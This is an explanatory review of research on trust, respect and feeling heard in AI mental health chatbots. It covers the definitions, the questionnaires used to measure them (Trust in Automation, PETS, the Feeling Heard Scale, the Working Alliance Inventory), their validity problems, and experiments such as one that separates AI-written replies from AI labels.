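# Trust in AI mental health tools: emotional trust, perceived respect and whether users feel heard

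## What trust, respect and feeling heard mean when the listener is software

Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction who study trust in AI mental health tools examine why people confide in conversational software when they are distressed, what they expect from it, and whether they come back. A mental health chatbot is any conversational system that people use for emotional or psychological support, whether or not its makers intended that use. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from older research on relationships between colleagues, romantic partners, or therapists and clients, and only some of it fits software well.

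In an invented exchange, a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that she has slept badly for a week, that she shouted at her son over dinner, and that she is a terrible mother. The chatbot replies that a week of poor sleep makes most people more irritable and that one bad dinner is weak evidence of what kind of mother she is. It then asks whether she would rather talk through the evening or get suggestions for sleeping better.

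She can now make four separate judgements about the chatbot. She may judge it competent because its comments on sleep and temper are sensible. She may feel safe enough with it to disclose something worse without expecting ridicule. She may think it respects her because the reply let her decide what to do next. And she may feel that it heard her because the reply addressed her fear of being a bad mother as well as her insomnia.

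These judgements often agree, but they can easily differ. She would judge a correct list of sleep tips competent but feel unheard. A tender reply that told her to apologise to her son at once might leave her feeling heard but also pushed around. Or she could think the reply excellent and still close the window because she remembered that a company stores what she types.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

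The usual starting definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, even if the truster cannot monitor or control them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same definition to people who use language models for emotional support, and points out that these users disclose intimate feelings, so more can go wrong than a failed task.

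Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from things that resemble it, including cooperation and predictability, and these distinctions are useful for chatbots. People cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, and someone who writes to a chatbot at one in the morning may have none. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the boss's reaction and will keep bad news to himself. A chatbot that gives the same bland answer every time is predictable in a similarly unhelpful way.

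Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, distinguish trust from confidence. Trusting means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway, while a person who never considers that things could go wrong is only confident. By that standard, a user who has never wondered where her messages go does not trust the chatbot with her privacy.

The definition applies to a party whom the truster perceives "to act and react with volition". This seems awkward for software, since few people, if asked, would say that a chatbot has a will. But the condition concerns perception, and people often apply social rules to machines that they know to be machines. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) reviews a long line of experiments on this behaviour. Participants in early studies rated a computer's performance more highly in its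 presence than in its absence, as if to spare its feelings. People have also described self-checkout tills as shaming them in public, while knowing that neither the till nor its designer meant any offence. So a user can react to a chatbot as though it had intentions while sincerely denying that it has any. Researchers disagree about whether that reaction is enough for trust in the full sense, or whether the user must also believe that the chatbot has intentions.

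### Cognitive and emotional trust

Cognitive trust is based on judging that the other party, here a chatbot, is competent, reliable and honest. Emotional trust, which some papers call affective trust, is based on feeling safe, comfortable and cared for. Trust researchers usually trace this distinction to McAllister (1995), *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. McAllister called the two kinds cognition-based trust, which grows from evidence of reliability, and affect-based trust, which grows from mutual care and concern.

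McAllister surveyed 194 managers and professionals, recruited through an executive MBA programme in southern California. Each participant from the programme brought in two colleagues, one of those they worked with best and one of those they worked with less well. The questionnaire's cognitive statements covered matters such as a colleague's track record. One of the emotional statements was that the respondent can talk freely to the colleague about difficulties at work and know that the colleague "will want to listen". The two kinds of trust were related but distinguishable, with a correlation of .63, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

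In a survey of office workers, done decades before anyone could confide in a language model, managers placed more emotional trust in colleagues who dealt with them often and in colleagues who reported giving them friendly, personal attention, such as taking time to listen to their worries. Practical help with a heavy workload was not associated with emotional trust. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot show that listening caused the trust.

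McAllister's explanation of why listening should matter is hard to apply to software. People come to feel that a colleague cares when they see the colleague freely choose to do something outside the job description and without obvious profit. Answering users is all a chatbot does, even at one in the morning, and the company behind it may well gain from the conversation. The woman in the example therefore cannot take the chatbot's effort as a sign of care, as she could if a colleague stayed late to talk. Another of McAllister's statements, that both parties would feel a loss if one of them had to move away, makes little sense for a chatbot.

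In 2006 information-systems researchers applied the split to software anyway, in an experiment with two commercial recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. They treated emotional trust as the feeling a personalised technology produces in its user, so it no longer required the other side to feel anything. When shoppers considered using the agent to help them decide, their judgement of its competence and honesty affected their intention to use it partly directly and partly through how they felt about it. When they considered letting the agent decide for them, that judgement affected their intention only through how they felt. Shopping is very different from seeking help with distress, but people make themselves vulnerable both when they let software choose for them and when they tell it a secret.

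*Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* found that in workplaces, high cognitive trust could mostly substitute for emotional trust when people decided whether to rely on someone, but not when they decided whether to disclose something to them. If this carries over to chatbots, users could consider a system accurate and still tell it very little about what troubles them.

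Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) criticize the split between cognition-based and affect-based trust in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*. They object that what McAllister called affect-based trust contains rather little affect. Expecting a colleague to respond kindly is a belief about the relationship, which a person can hold without feeling any particular emotion. They would keep a single kind of trust, the willingness to be vulnerable, and allow that both thoughts and feelings can contribute to it. The two terms are still compatible with this view if they describe what a person's trust is based on.

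McAllister expected that mature emotional trust could persist after the evidence that first supported it was gone, because people explain away the lapses of someone they feel close to. Automation researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system's actual behaviour warrants. Emotional trust that persists without supporting evidence would be badly calibrated.

### Feeling heard, and the therapeutic alliance

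A person feels heard when she senses that the listener paid attention to what she said, understood it and valued it. Psychologists had used the phrase for years without defining it precisely. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg assembled a five-part definition from research on couples, healthcare, law, organisations and communication. The speaker has a voice, meaning the chance to say what she wants. The listener gives attention, empathy and respect. The two also share common ground, a sense that "we" understand each other.

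The idea of voice comes from research on fair procedures, in which people value the chance to speak even when they do not influence the decision. Two people establish common ground when one says something, the other shows how they understood it, and the first confirms or corrects that understanding. In the invented exchange, the chatbot's remark about "what kind of mother she is" is the second step, and the woman could still reply that it missed the point.

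For Roos and colleagues, feeling heard is entirely a matter of the speaker's perception. A listener can do everything right and leave the speaker feeling unheard, and presumably the reverse can happen too. The concept can therefore apply to software, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the listener. Common ground is the hardest part to apply because it needs a "we", and a user may not be willing to count herself and a program as one. In their surveys of Dutch and American adults, people's answers reflected a single feeling rather than five separate ones.

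The definition of feeling heard includes respect, so "it respected me" and "it heard me" overlap. When a study finds the two rising together, that overlap accounts for part of the result.

Clinicians have a related concept, the therapeutic alliance. The psychotherapy researcher Edward Bordin defined it in 1979 as the bond between client and helper together with their agreement on goals and on the tasks meant to achieve them. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes the alliance as closely linked to trust and treats it as another way to look at trust between people and AI. An alliance requires more than feeling heard. If the woman wants to talk about the dinner and the chatbot steers her into a breathing exercise, she may like it and even feel that the chatbot understood her, but the two have not agreed on what they are doing. A person can also feel fully heard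 in a single conversation that has no goal.

### Two kinds of respect

Moral philosophers have long puzzled over how everyone can be owed equal respect when people plainly deserve more or less of it according to how they behave. In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), Stephen Darwall answered that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person with a standing of their own. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for their character or conduct. A judge owes recognition respect even to a defendant she has every reason to think badly of. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, notes that the distinction has become common, though he would rather separate hierarchical from egalitarian respect.

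If the chatbot had told the woman that she was clearly a wonderful and devoted mother, it would have offered something like appraisal respect, on almost no evidence. When it asked what she wanted to do next, it offered something like recognition respect. A system can praise a user while ignoring what she has asked for, and she may enjoy the praise but still feel that she wasn't consulted.

Perceived respect, the term that matters for research on users, is closer to recognition. It is the user's sense that the system treats her as a person whose views and choices count. Alberts and colleagues base their proposed duties of respect for conversational AI on a similar idea, that people need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. Perceived judgement, by contrast, is the user's sense that the listener is condemning her or reaching conclusions without understanding her. A user who doesn't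 feel condemned may still not feel respected, for instance when a chatbot accepts everything she writes with the same cheerfulness.

### The systems and the people who use them

Some chatbots, such as Woebot, Wysa and Therabot, are designed for mental health support. Others, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants that people use for emotional support as well as for tasks such as homework and cooking. Companion apps such as Replika, which offer an artificial friend or partner, fall between the two, though Volpato and colleagues group them with the general-purpose products.

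The tools also differ in how they produce replies. A scripted, or rule-based, tool uses replies that people wrote in advance. It offers the user buttons or looks for certain words and intentions in her message, matches what it finds to a branch of a decision tree, and shows the reply stored there. Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text, from which it learns statistical patterns of language, and then adapt it to tasks such as conversation. It generates each reply from the conversation so far, a word or part of a word at a time. A purpose-built tool can also run on a language model, as Therabot does.

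A script gives clinicians control over every sentence, but its replies may not fit what the user wrote. According to the research that Volpato and colleagues review, clinical outcomes improve with rule-based chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and action. Users repeatedly complain that these tools are rigid and generic. If the woman writes that the problem is her son and has nothing to do with sleep, the script may have no branch for that correction, whereas a language model can take it up in its next reply. In the same review, users of language models describe them as far better than earlier digital tools, but also report empathy that seems false and unexpected changes in behaviour after software updates. Findings about one kind of chatbot may therefore not apply to the other, and the age of a study often indicates which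 kind its participants used.

Using AI for mental health support or companionship is now common. More than one in three UK residents use AI to support their mental health, according to *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025), a University of Sussex news release that does not name the survey behind the figure. Volpato and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Those teenagers may have wanted entertainment as much as comfort, so the survey does not directly measure how many sought emotional support.

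### Three views of where trust comes from

Explanations of why people trust AI mental health tools with their distress fall roughly into three groups. The first holds that users feel heard when a reply is attentive and accurate, whatever produced it. The second holds that the same reply is worth much less to users unless they believe it comes from someone who can understand them. The third holds that trust depends on the service around the conversation, including whether it keeps messages private, remembers earlier conversations and works consistently.

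## How trust, respect and feeling heard are measured

Researchers nearly always measure what users felt with a questionnaire. Participants talk to a chatbot, or watch a video of someone else using one, and then rate how much they agree with a list of statements. The researchers combine the ratings into a score and call it "trust" or "empathy". That label is a poor guide to what participants were asked, because two papers can both report on trust when participants in one rated whether the system was reliable and participants in the other rated whether it was caring.

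### Trust

Jian and colleagues published the Trust in Automation scale in 2000 to measure trust between people and automated systems of any kind. It is one of the most widely used questionnaires about trust in machines. People rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The researcher subtracts each unfavourable answer from 8, so that strong disagreement with "The system is deceptive" counts as 7, and then averages all twelve scores.

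In *Supporting mental health self-care discovery through a chatbot* (2023), Moilanen, van Berkel and colleagues gave the scale to 80 students who had searched for self-care methods such as meditation. Half used a plain web page, and half used the same search tool inside a scripted, purpose-built chatbot. Overall trust averaged 4.64 for the chatbot and 4.87 for the web page, a difference that could be due to chance. On the seven favourable statements alone, the chatbot averaged 4.07 and the web page 4.57. On the unfavourable statements, chatbot users were, if anything, slightly less suspicious. Combining both sets of statements into one average hides this pattern, because people can lack confidence in a tool without being suspicious of it.

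Moilanen and colleagues tested twelve statements separately and drew most of their conclusions from two, on security and integrity, where the chatbot scored lower. Neither difference would be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below about .004. The reported values are .042 and .014.

Some of the wording is also poorly suited to conversation. "The system provides security" could refer to encryption or to a feeling of safety, and "I am familiar with the system" is more about experience than trust. Nothing on the list is about feeling cared for, so a high score mostly reflects cognitive trust. The woman who wrote to a chatbot about shouting at her son could agree with nearly every favourable statement and still not want to tell the chatbot anything more.

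Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a questionnaire to measure both cognitive and emotional trust in AI. They collected adjectives from older trust questionnaires, including McAllister's, and paired each with an opposite. In this format, called a semantic differential, people mark a point between two words, such as "unreliable" and "reliable". It reduces the effect of some people's tendency to agree with any statement they read. Eighteen of the final 27 pairs measure cognitive trust, including incompetent–competent and dishonest–honest. The other nine measure emotional trust, including apathetic–empathetic, ignoring–caring and impatient–patient. In the first study, people answered on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, and each set of pairs had its own score.

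Shang and colleagues developed their scale using answers from 151 Americans, who read short descriptions of human or AI assistants that diagnosed illness, drove taxis, coached exercise or tutored students. None of the scenarios involved confiding in anyone. The researchers later included emotional support in a small check, in which 44 people read dialogues that began with a user saying he felt lonely.

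All nine emotional pairs describe the assistant, and none concerns whether the user feels safe or comfortable, which is how most people would recognise emotional trust in themselves. A user might call a chatbot empathetic, caring and patient and still feel uneasy about confiding in it. The score is therefore close to a measure of perceived empathy. One pair is judgemental–open-minded, so the emotional trust score already includes perceived judgement, which this field often treats as a separate topic.

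Researchers also disagree about which qualities count as emotional trust and which as cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues point out that one team measured emotional trust in AI by combining benevolence and integrity, while another team classed the same two qualities as cognitive trust. In Shang and colleagues' own scale, honesty and fairness are cognitive, and caring and altruism are emotional.

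### Empathy, listening and respect

The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) is a questionnaire about empathy that also includes trust. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) designed it to compare how empathic interactive systems seem to their users, whether the system is a companion robot or an office app. People rate ten statements by moving a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six statements form the Emotional Responsiveness part, including "The system considered my mental state" and "The system sympathized with me". The other four form the Understanding and Trust part. Three of these are about whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is "I trusted the system".

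Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, who used PETS in an experiment on chatbots that display their "thinking", describe the total as a weighted sum of the two parts. Their published averages fit weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In one group, for example, subscores of 39.17 and 71.62 go with a total of 52.15. So:

PETS total = 0.6 × Emotional Responsiveness + 0.4 × Understanding and Trust

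Because six of the ten statements belong to one part and four to the other, this is the same as averaging all ten sliders.

Suppose one user gives a chatbot 40 for Emotional Responsiveness and 70 for Understanding and Trust, and another gives it 60 and 40. With the two scores weighted 0.6 and 0.4, both users' totals are 52 (24 + 28 and 36 + 16). But the first user found the chatbot cold and thought it understood what she wanted, while the second found it warm and thought it missed the point. A designer who saw only the totals would conclude that they had the same experience, and a researcher who found that users with higher totals were more willing to return could not tell whether warmth or understanding was responsible.

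The same thing can happen inside the four-statement part. A user who gives 90 to each of the three statements about understanding and 10 to "I trusted the system" scores 70, the same as a user who gives 70 to all four. Measuring trust with PETS therefore requires looking at the score for that one statement.

Roos and colleagues based the eight-item Feeling Heard Scale on their five-part definition of feeling heard, which includes respect, and tested it in two population surveys, of 194 and 1,000 people. The scale gives one score for feeling heard and no separate score for respect, so researchers need another measure of respect to study whether respectful treatment makes people feel heard. The surveys concerned relationships between people, and users of a chatbot might experience some of the five components without the others.

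Psychotherapy researchers have measured the therapeutic alliance since 1989 with the Working Alliance Inventory, by Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg. Its 36 statements follow Bordin's definition, with twelve each on goals, tasks and the bond, and there are short forms with twelve statements in all. Clients rate how often or how strongly each statement applies to their therapist. To use the inventory with software, researchers usually replace the therapist's name with the name of the app or chatbot. This works for agreement about what to work on but less well for the bond. One bond statement is that the client and the therapist respect each other, so a user who agrees has to suppose that the software respects her. A six-item digital version leaves out mutual liking and respect. It includes trusting the app to guide the user towards her goals and finding the app easy to use, though ease of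 use doesn't apply to a therapist.

Cox and colleagues measured respect with a single statement, "The chatbot treated me with respect," which people rated from 1 to 7. The statement is clear and quick to answer, but people could agree with it for different reasons. One user may mean that the chatbot was polite, and another that it left the decision to her, which is closer to what Darwall called recognition respect. The three groups in the experiment averaged between 5.26 and 5.51, with no reliable difference. With only one item, we can't tell whether nothing in the experiment affected respect or whether most people agree with such a broad statement about a courteous chatbot, which would hide a real difference.

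### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable when it gives steady results. Researchers usually report internal consistency, which is the extent to which people who agree with one statement in a set also agree with the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and values above about .8 count as good. If a scale has k items of equal spread and the average correlation between them is r, then:

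alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long scale can reach a high alpha even when its items correlate only moderately. If the average correlation between items is .5, four items give an alpha of .80 and eighteen give .95. Shang and colleagues report alphas of .98 for their eighteen cognitive pairs and .96 for their nine emotional pairs. The two parts of PETS have alphas of .96 and .87.

Schmidmaier and colleagues also tested whether scores stay steady over time by having 51 participants rate videos of people using various systems, then rate them again twelve weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at .92 for Emotional Responsiveness and .67 for Understanding and Trust. The .92 is probably high partly because the videos showed either a sympathetic companion or a plain application, which almost anyone would rate far apart both times. Judgements of understanding and trust seem to have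 shifted more, but it is hard to know whether people changed their minds or just answered less carefully.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Consistent answers do not establish this. If a researcher labelled a questionnaire about politeness "trust", people might answer it very consistently, which would produce a high alpha even though the questionnaire did not measure trust.

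Factor analysis is one of the main tools for studying questionnaire answers about trust, respect and feeling heard. A researcher works out how few underlying tendencies, or factors, could account for the correlations between the answers. If people who agree that a system considered their mental state also tend to agree that it sympathised with them, one factor may lie behind both answers. The strength of the link between an answer and a factor is called its loading, and a loading close to 1 means the answer follows the factor closely.

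Schmidmaier and colleagues drew 100 candidate statements from interviews, and experts cut these to 38 through ratings and discussions. Then 324 people each judged a system from one of 18 recorded scenarios, two of which were about seeking mental health support. The team removed statements with lopsided or redundant answers, ran a factor analysis on the remaining 26, and found two factors. They kept the twelve statements that loaded at .75 or more on one factor. They dropped two more after a check with 200 new participants showed an imperfect fit, and the final ten fitted well when tested with another 100 people.

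The researchers dropped "The system understood my perspective" because it loaded about equally on both factors. They also dropped "The system cared about me," which loaded at .68 on the emotional factor, and "The system made me feel comfortable," which loaded at .59 on the factor that includes trust, because both loadings were below the cutoff. Emotional trust is usually defined as feeling both cared for and comfortable, but in these data the two statements loaded on different factors.

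Discarding items that don't clearly follow one factor is normal and makes a short questionnaire easier to interpret, but it also makes the remaining factors look more separate than people's judgements are. Shang and colleagues removed six of their original 33 adjective pairs, including insincere–sincere and discouraging–supportive, because the answers did not follow either factor clearly enough. Yet sincerity and support are surely part of how people decide whether to confide in someone.

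Two scales with different names should also give different results, a requirement called discriminant validity. A common test is whether the factor underlying a scale explains more of the variation in that scale's items than it shares with other factors. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, had people discuss a distressing personal problem with one or two AI agents built on a general-purpose language model, then rate how trustworthy the agents were and how much the support had helped. The trustworthiness factor explained 82% of the variation in its three items but shared only 8% of its variation with helpfulness, so people in that experiment clearly distinguished between the two.

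PETS does worse on the same test. Schmidmaier and colleagues' published loadings imply that the Understanding and Trust factor explains about 64% of the variation in its own four items, but it shares about 71% of its variation with Emotional Responsiveness (the square of their .84 correlation). A large part of the reason is that the trust statement loads at .60, while the three statements about understanding load at .81 or higher. This matters little for PETS as a measure of perceived empathy, since its designers expected the two parts to be related, but it is a reason not to treat the subscores as independent measurements of warmth and trust.

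In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 200 Chinese speakers with 200 people who had answered in English. The scale's two factors correlated at .94 in Chinese and .85 in English, and a single-factor model fitted the Chinese answers almost as well as a two-factor model. The item "I trusted the system" also loaded more strongly in Chinese (.74, compared with .63 in English), which the researchers tentatively connect with a more relational idea of trust.

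In the translation study, Chinese and English speakers gave the empathic systems similar scores, but Chinese speakers rated the unempathic applications much higher than English speakers did, with medians up to 52 points apart on Emotional Responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues offer three explanations: Chinese respondents may avoid the bottom end of a scale, the two groups came from different recruitment companies, or people in the two cultures may interpret a lack of empathy differently. Differences in raw scores between countries may therefore have little to do with the chatbots.

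Shang and colleagues tested whether emotional trust was distinct from moral trust by giving 168 people two measures, the pairs the researchers had developed and an established questionnaire about moral trust in robots. The answers fell into three factors, roughly cognitive, emotional and moral. However, several cognitive pairs, including those for consistency and predictability, did not stay within one factor. In the earlier development study, the cognitive and emotional factors had correlated at .78.

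These scales have weaknesses, but their developers published validity evidence that readers can inspect. A lot of research on wellbeing chatbots offers none. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a systematic review of how researchers assess conversational agents for mental wellbeing, which found no cited validity evidence for more than half of the survey instruments. Some of those instruments may still be good, and some researchers may have left out a reference that exists, but readers can't tell which measures are sound. Amat-Lefort and colleagues responded by building and validating their own seven-construct survey scale, but most researchers still borrow existing scales.

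Schmidmaier and colleagues found that researchers had mostly measured machine empathy by rewording questionnaires about human empathy or picking a few items from them. Evidence that a questionnaire works for therapists does not necessarily apply once researchers replace "therapist" with "system" and drop half the items. People may also understand the new statements differently from how the researchers intended, as the one about mutual respect suggests.

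### When two measures contain the same question

Many studies report that people who feel heard by a chatbot also trust it more, or that perceived empathy and trust rise together. Part of such a correlation can come from the questionnaires, because if the same statement or a close paraphrase counts towards both scores, the scores will correlate to some extent whatever people feel.

The Understanding and Trust score in PETS includes the item "I trusted the system", so it can correlate with a separate trust question even if feeling understood and trusting a system are unrelated. Suppose they are unrelated, and everyone answers the separate question exactly as they answered the PETS item. If all four items in the score have the same spread, the correlation is .50 when the three items about understanding are independent of one another and .32 when those three always agree. A researcher could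 mistake either figure for evidence that feeling understood is related to trust, but both come entirely from the shared question. Using the ten-item total reduces the problem but does not remove it.

In *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Motivational Messages by a Virtual Agent*, Tielman, Neerincx and Brinkman (2019) tested an animated character meant to encourage patients during therapy for post-traumatic stress. The 207 participants imagined themselves as its patients. The score for "feeling of being heard" had seven items. Two came from a patient satisfaction questionnaire, two from a questionnaire about trust in one's physician, and three were new: that the agent took you seriously, replied appropriately and listened to your preferences.

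The three new items fit the idea of being heard very well. The two trust items from the physician scale make it hard to use the score as evidence on whether being heard leads to trust. On the same assumptions as before, with both of these items matching a separate trust question, the score would correlate with trust at between .37 and .67 even if being heard and trusting were unrelated. The same problem affects experiments, because a message that raised both trust items by a point and changed nothing else would raise the average for "being heard" by two-sevenths of a point.

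Tielman and colleagues report an alpha of .96 for the seven items, so participants tended to answer all of them similarly. Feeling heard and trusting a helper may really be very close, or participants who liked the agent may have rated it highly on everything, and alpha can't distinguish between these explanations. The second, known as a halo effect, can raise correlations even between questionnaires that share no wording, especially when people complete both in one sitting with the same kind of slider.

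In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students played an investment game with advice from a chatbot and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each round. The paper calls this rating "affective trust", although nothing about it was specifically emotional. The average fell from 8.23 to 6.18 when the chatbot's advice first lost money and recovered after the next profit. Ratings of the chatbot's competence would also have fallen and recovered this way. Anyone who searches for studies of emotional trust by that term will find this rating alongside the nine adjective pairs of Shang and colleagues, though the two measures have very little in common.

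### What people report and what they do

One way to avoid these problems is to observe behaviour. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so a person who takes a risk on someone's word gives evidence of trust without filling in a questionnaire. In the investment game, each student received 100 virtual coins per round and decided how many to stake on the chatbot's recommendation. The experimenters wrote two versions of the chatbot, one that spoke like a friend and one that spoke like a servant and called the student "master". Human operators typed the replies for both versions.

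In the first round, students staked an average of 76 coins with the friendly version of the chatbot and 66 with the servile one. Their trust ratings for that round, 7.25 and 7.55, did not differ reliably. The second round showed the same pattern. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have missed the difference in stakes.

However, students staked their coins before they knew the result and gave their ratings afterwards, when both groups had just made a profit. The ratings may have reflected satisfaction with the profit, and ratings taken before the result might have matched the stakes better. After the first loss, the pattern reversed. Ratings fell more for the servile chatbot (by 2.58 points) than for the friendly one (by 1.53), while the cuts in students' stakes did not differ reliably.

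People also act for reasons other than trust. Students staked more in the last round than in any other, about 79 coins on average, although they had just lost money and given the chatbot their lowest rating of the game. Mou and colleagues attribute this to people going all in at the end. Judged by the stakes alone, trust would seem to have peaked right after a failure.

Telling a mental health chatbot something private is the closest equivalent to staking coins. Researchers can count how much a user writes, or have readers unfamiliar with the experiment judge how personal it is. Either measure avoids the halo problem, but participants in many experiments have little choice about disclosing. Cox and colleagues instructed participants to describe a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling, and Hu and colleagues required at least five rounds of conversation about a distressing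 problem. We can learn little from people who were paid to disclose about whether they would have done so at home.

Anyone with access to a company's records can easily count return visits, but these are weak evidence of trust. A user who stops may simply feel better, and one who returns often may have reasons other than trust. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that trust did not drive use among older people and people of lower socioeconomic status, who were motivated by practical benefits such as getting a reply at any hour.

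Most studies ask people to predict or recall whether they return to a chatbot, rather than observing it. Cox and colleagues had people rate the statement "I would want to talk to the chatbot again for this kind of problem", which measures an intention formed a few minutes after the conversation. Amat-Lefort and colleagues named their outcome "actual system use", but they measured it by asking people how often they use a language model for emotional support. People who feel positive about chatbots may well overestimate both their trust and their use, so a correlation between the two is open to the same halo effect as a correlation between two ratings.

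Staking coins on a recommendation is a form of reliance, and the workplace research on trust intentions found that relying on someone and disclosing to them depend on trust in different ways. A chatbot's manner may well have very different effects on what people will tell it and how much they will bet on its advice, and an investment game cannot show that difference.

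## The view that a good reply is enough to make people feel heard

The chatbot in the invented exchange acknowledged the woman's fear, treated her irritability as normal and asked before offering suggestions. On one view of trust, a reply is enough to make a person feel heard if it names her emotion accurately, validates it (treats it as understandable) and holds back advice. These are all properties of the text, so on this view it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program wrote it.

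Roos and colleagues define feeling heard only in terms of what the speaker perceives, which allows for the possibility that a good reply is enough. It is also reasonable to expect good replies from language models, because they learn from human writing that includes a great deal of consolation, and they don't get tired or impatient. In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), the psychologist Desmond Ong says that AI "has learned all the right things to say".

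In the same article, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the crowd at a 1906 livestock fair whose guesses at an animal's weight varied widely but averaged close to the truth. He suggests that a model's reply resembles an average of how people console each other, with individual clumsiness smoothed away. Thornton means this to make AI empathy look less impressive, but it doesn't count against the view that a good reply is enough, which depends only on the replies being good.

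### Separating the reply from its label

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested both parts of this view, that software can write replies that make people feel heard and that it doesn't matter who people think wrote them. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, describes the design and repeats the analysis on the study's public data.

Participants described a complex personal situation they were dealing with and rated how strongly they felt six emotions. Other participants replied to some of these descriptions, aiming to make the person feel understood, and Bing Chat, then Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, wrote replies of similar length to the rest. Later, 456 people came back, read the reply to their situation and rated from 1 to 7 how much it made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

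The researchers also told each participant whether a human or Bing Chat had written the reply, and they varied this label independently of the actual author. Some participants therefore read Bing Chat's words believing that a human had written them, or the reverse.

If every label had been truthful, the experiment could only have compared AI replies labelled as AI with human replies labelled as human. A tie would then have been impossible to interpret, because the replies might have been equally good, or better writing might have made up for an off-putting label. With all four combinations, the two effects come apart. Suppose an AI-written reply adds *w* points to feeling heard and an AI label takes away *c* points:

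score = baseline + *w* (if AI wrote it) − *c* (if the label says AI)

Comparing everyone who read an AI reply with everyone who read a human one gives *w*, because both groups contain the same mix of labels. Comparing readers by label gives *c* in the same way. The difference between AI and human replies when both are labelled truthfully is *w* − *c*.

People felt more heard by replies that AI had written, but less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. The course page gives *F* = 22.0 for the actual source and *F* = 30.3 for the label, where chance alone would usually produce a value near 1. If the groups were about equal in size, these figures mean that AI authorship raised ratings by roughly 0.6 points and the AI label lowered them by roughly 0.7 points. The label lowered ratings by about the same amount whoever had written the reply (the test for a difference gave *p* = .937).

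So *w* − *c* is close to zero. In a news release from the University of Southern California (USC, 2024), where the researchers worked, Wakslak similarly says that the two effects essentially cancelled each other out.

The label affected some judgements more than others. The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating associated with one factor after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

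| What people rated | Who actually wrote the reply | Who the label said wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was accurate | .060 | .015 |
| The responder understood me | .062 | .060 |
| I felt heard | .047 | .063 |
| I felt connected to the responder | .041 | .079 |

People who believed that Bing Chat had written the reply still mostly recognised that it got their situation right, but they felt less heard and less connected to the sender. The AI label lowered the connection score most. That score averages closeness, connection and trust, so it is the rating closest to emotional trust.

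This is a problem for the view in its strict form, since people rated the same replies lower when they were labelled as AI. Its defenders can reply that the label effect reflects attitudes to AI, which may change. According to USC, people who felt more positive about AI marked the labelled replies down less. Later findings are mixed on how general the penalty is. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found that even when people were not prompted to suspect AI help, suspecting it lowered the empathy they perceived, while *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports no such bias.

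Defenders of this view can also point out that a truthfully labelled AI reply did as well as a truthfully labelled human one. That comparison may be the one that matters to someone with nobody to talk to at one in the morning.

### What the better replies contained

Yin and colleagues also had Bing Chat and the human writers guess how strongly each person felt the six emotions, using the same scales on which people had rated their own feelings. One woman in the public data rated her happiness 2, sadness 7, fear 5, anger 5, surprise 4 and disgust 3. Bing Chat guessed 1, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 3, in the same order, an average error of 0.83 points. Overall, Bing Chat's guesses were more accurate than the human writers'.

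This supports the claim that software can identify what people feel from what they say. It more weakly supports the claim that naming the feeling makes them feel heard, because the guesses were numerical ratings and not part of the reply.

In a follow-up, outside raters judged that the AI's replies offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions, while the human writers talked more about their own experiences. Yin and colleagues describe the AI as more disciplined, and suggest that giving many practical suggestions is a less effective way to make people feel heard. That is plausible, but the replies differed in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of advice, researchers would have to add it to some replies and keep everything else the same.

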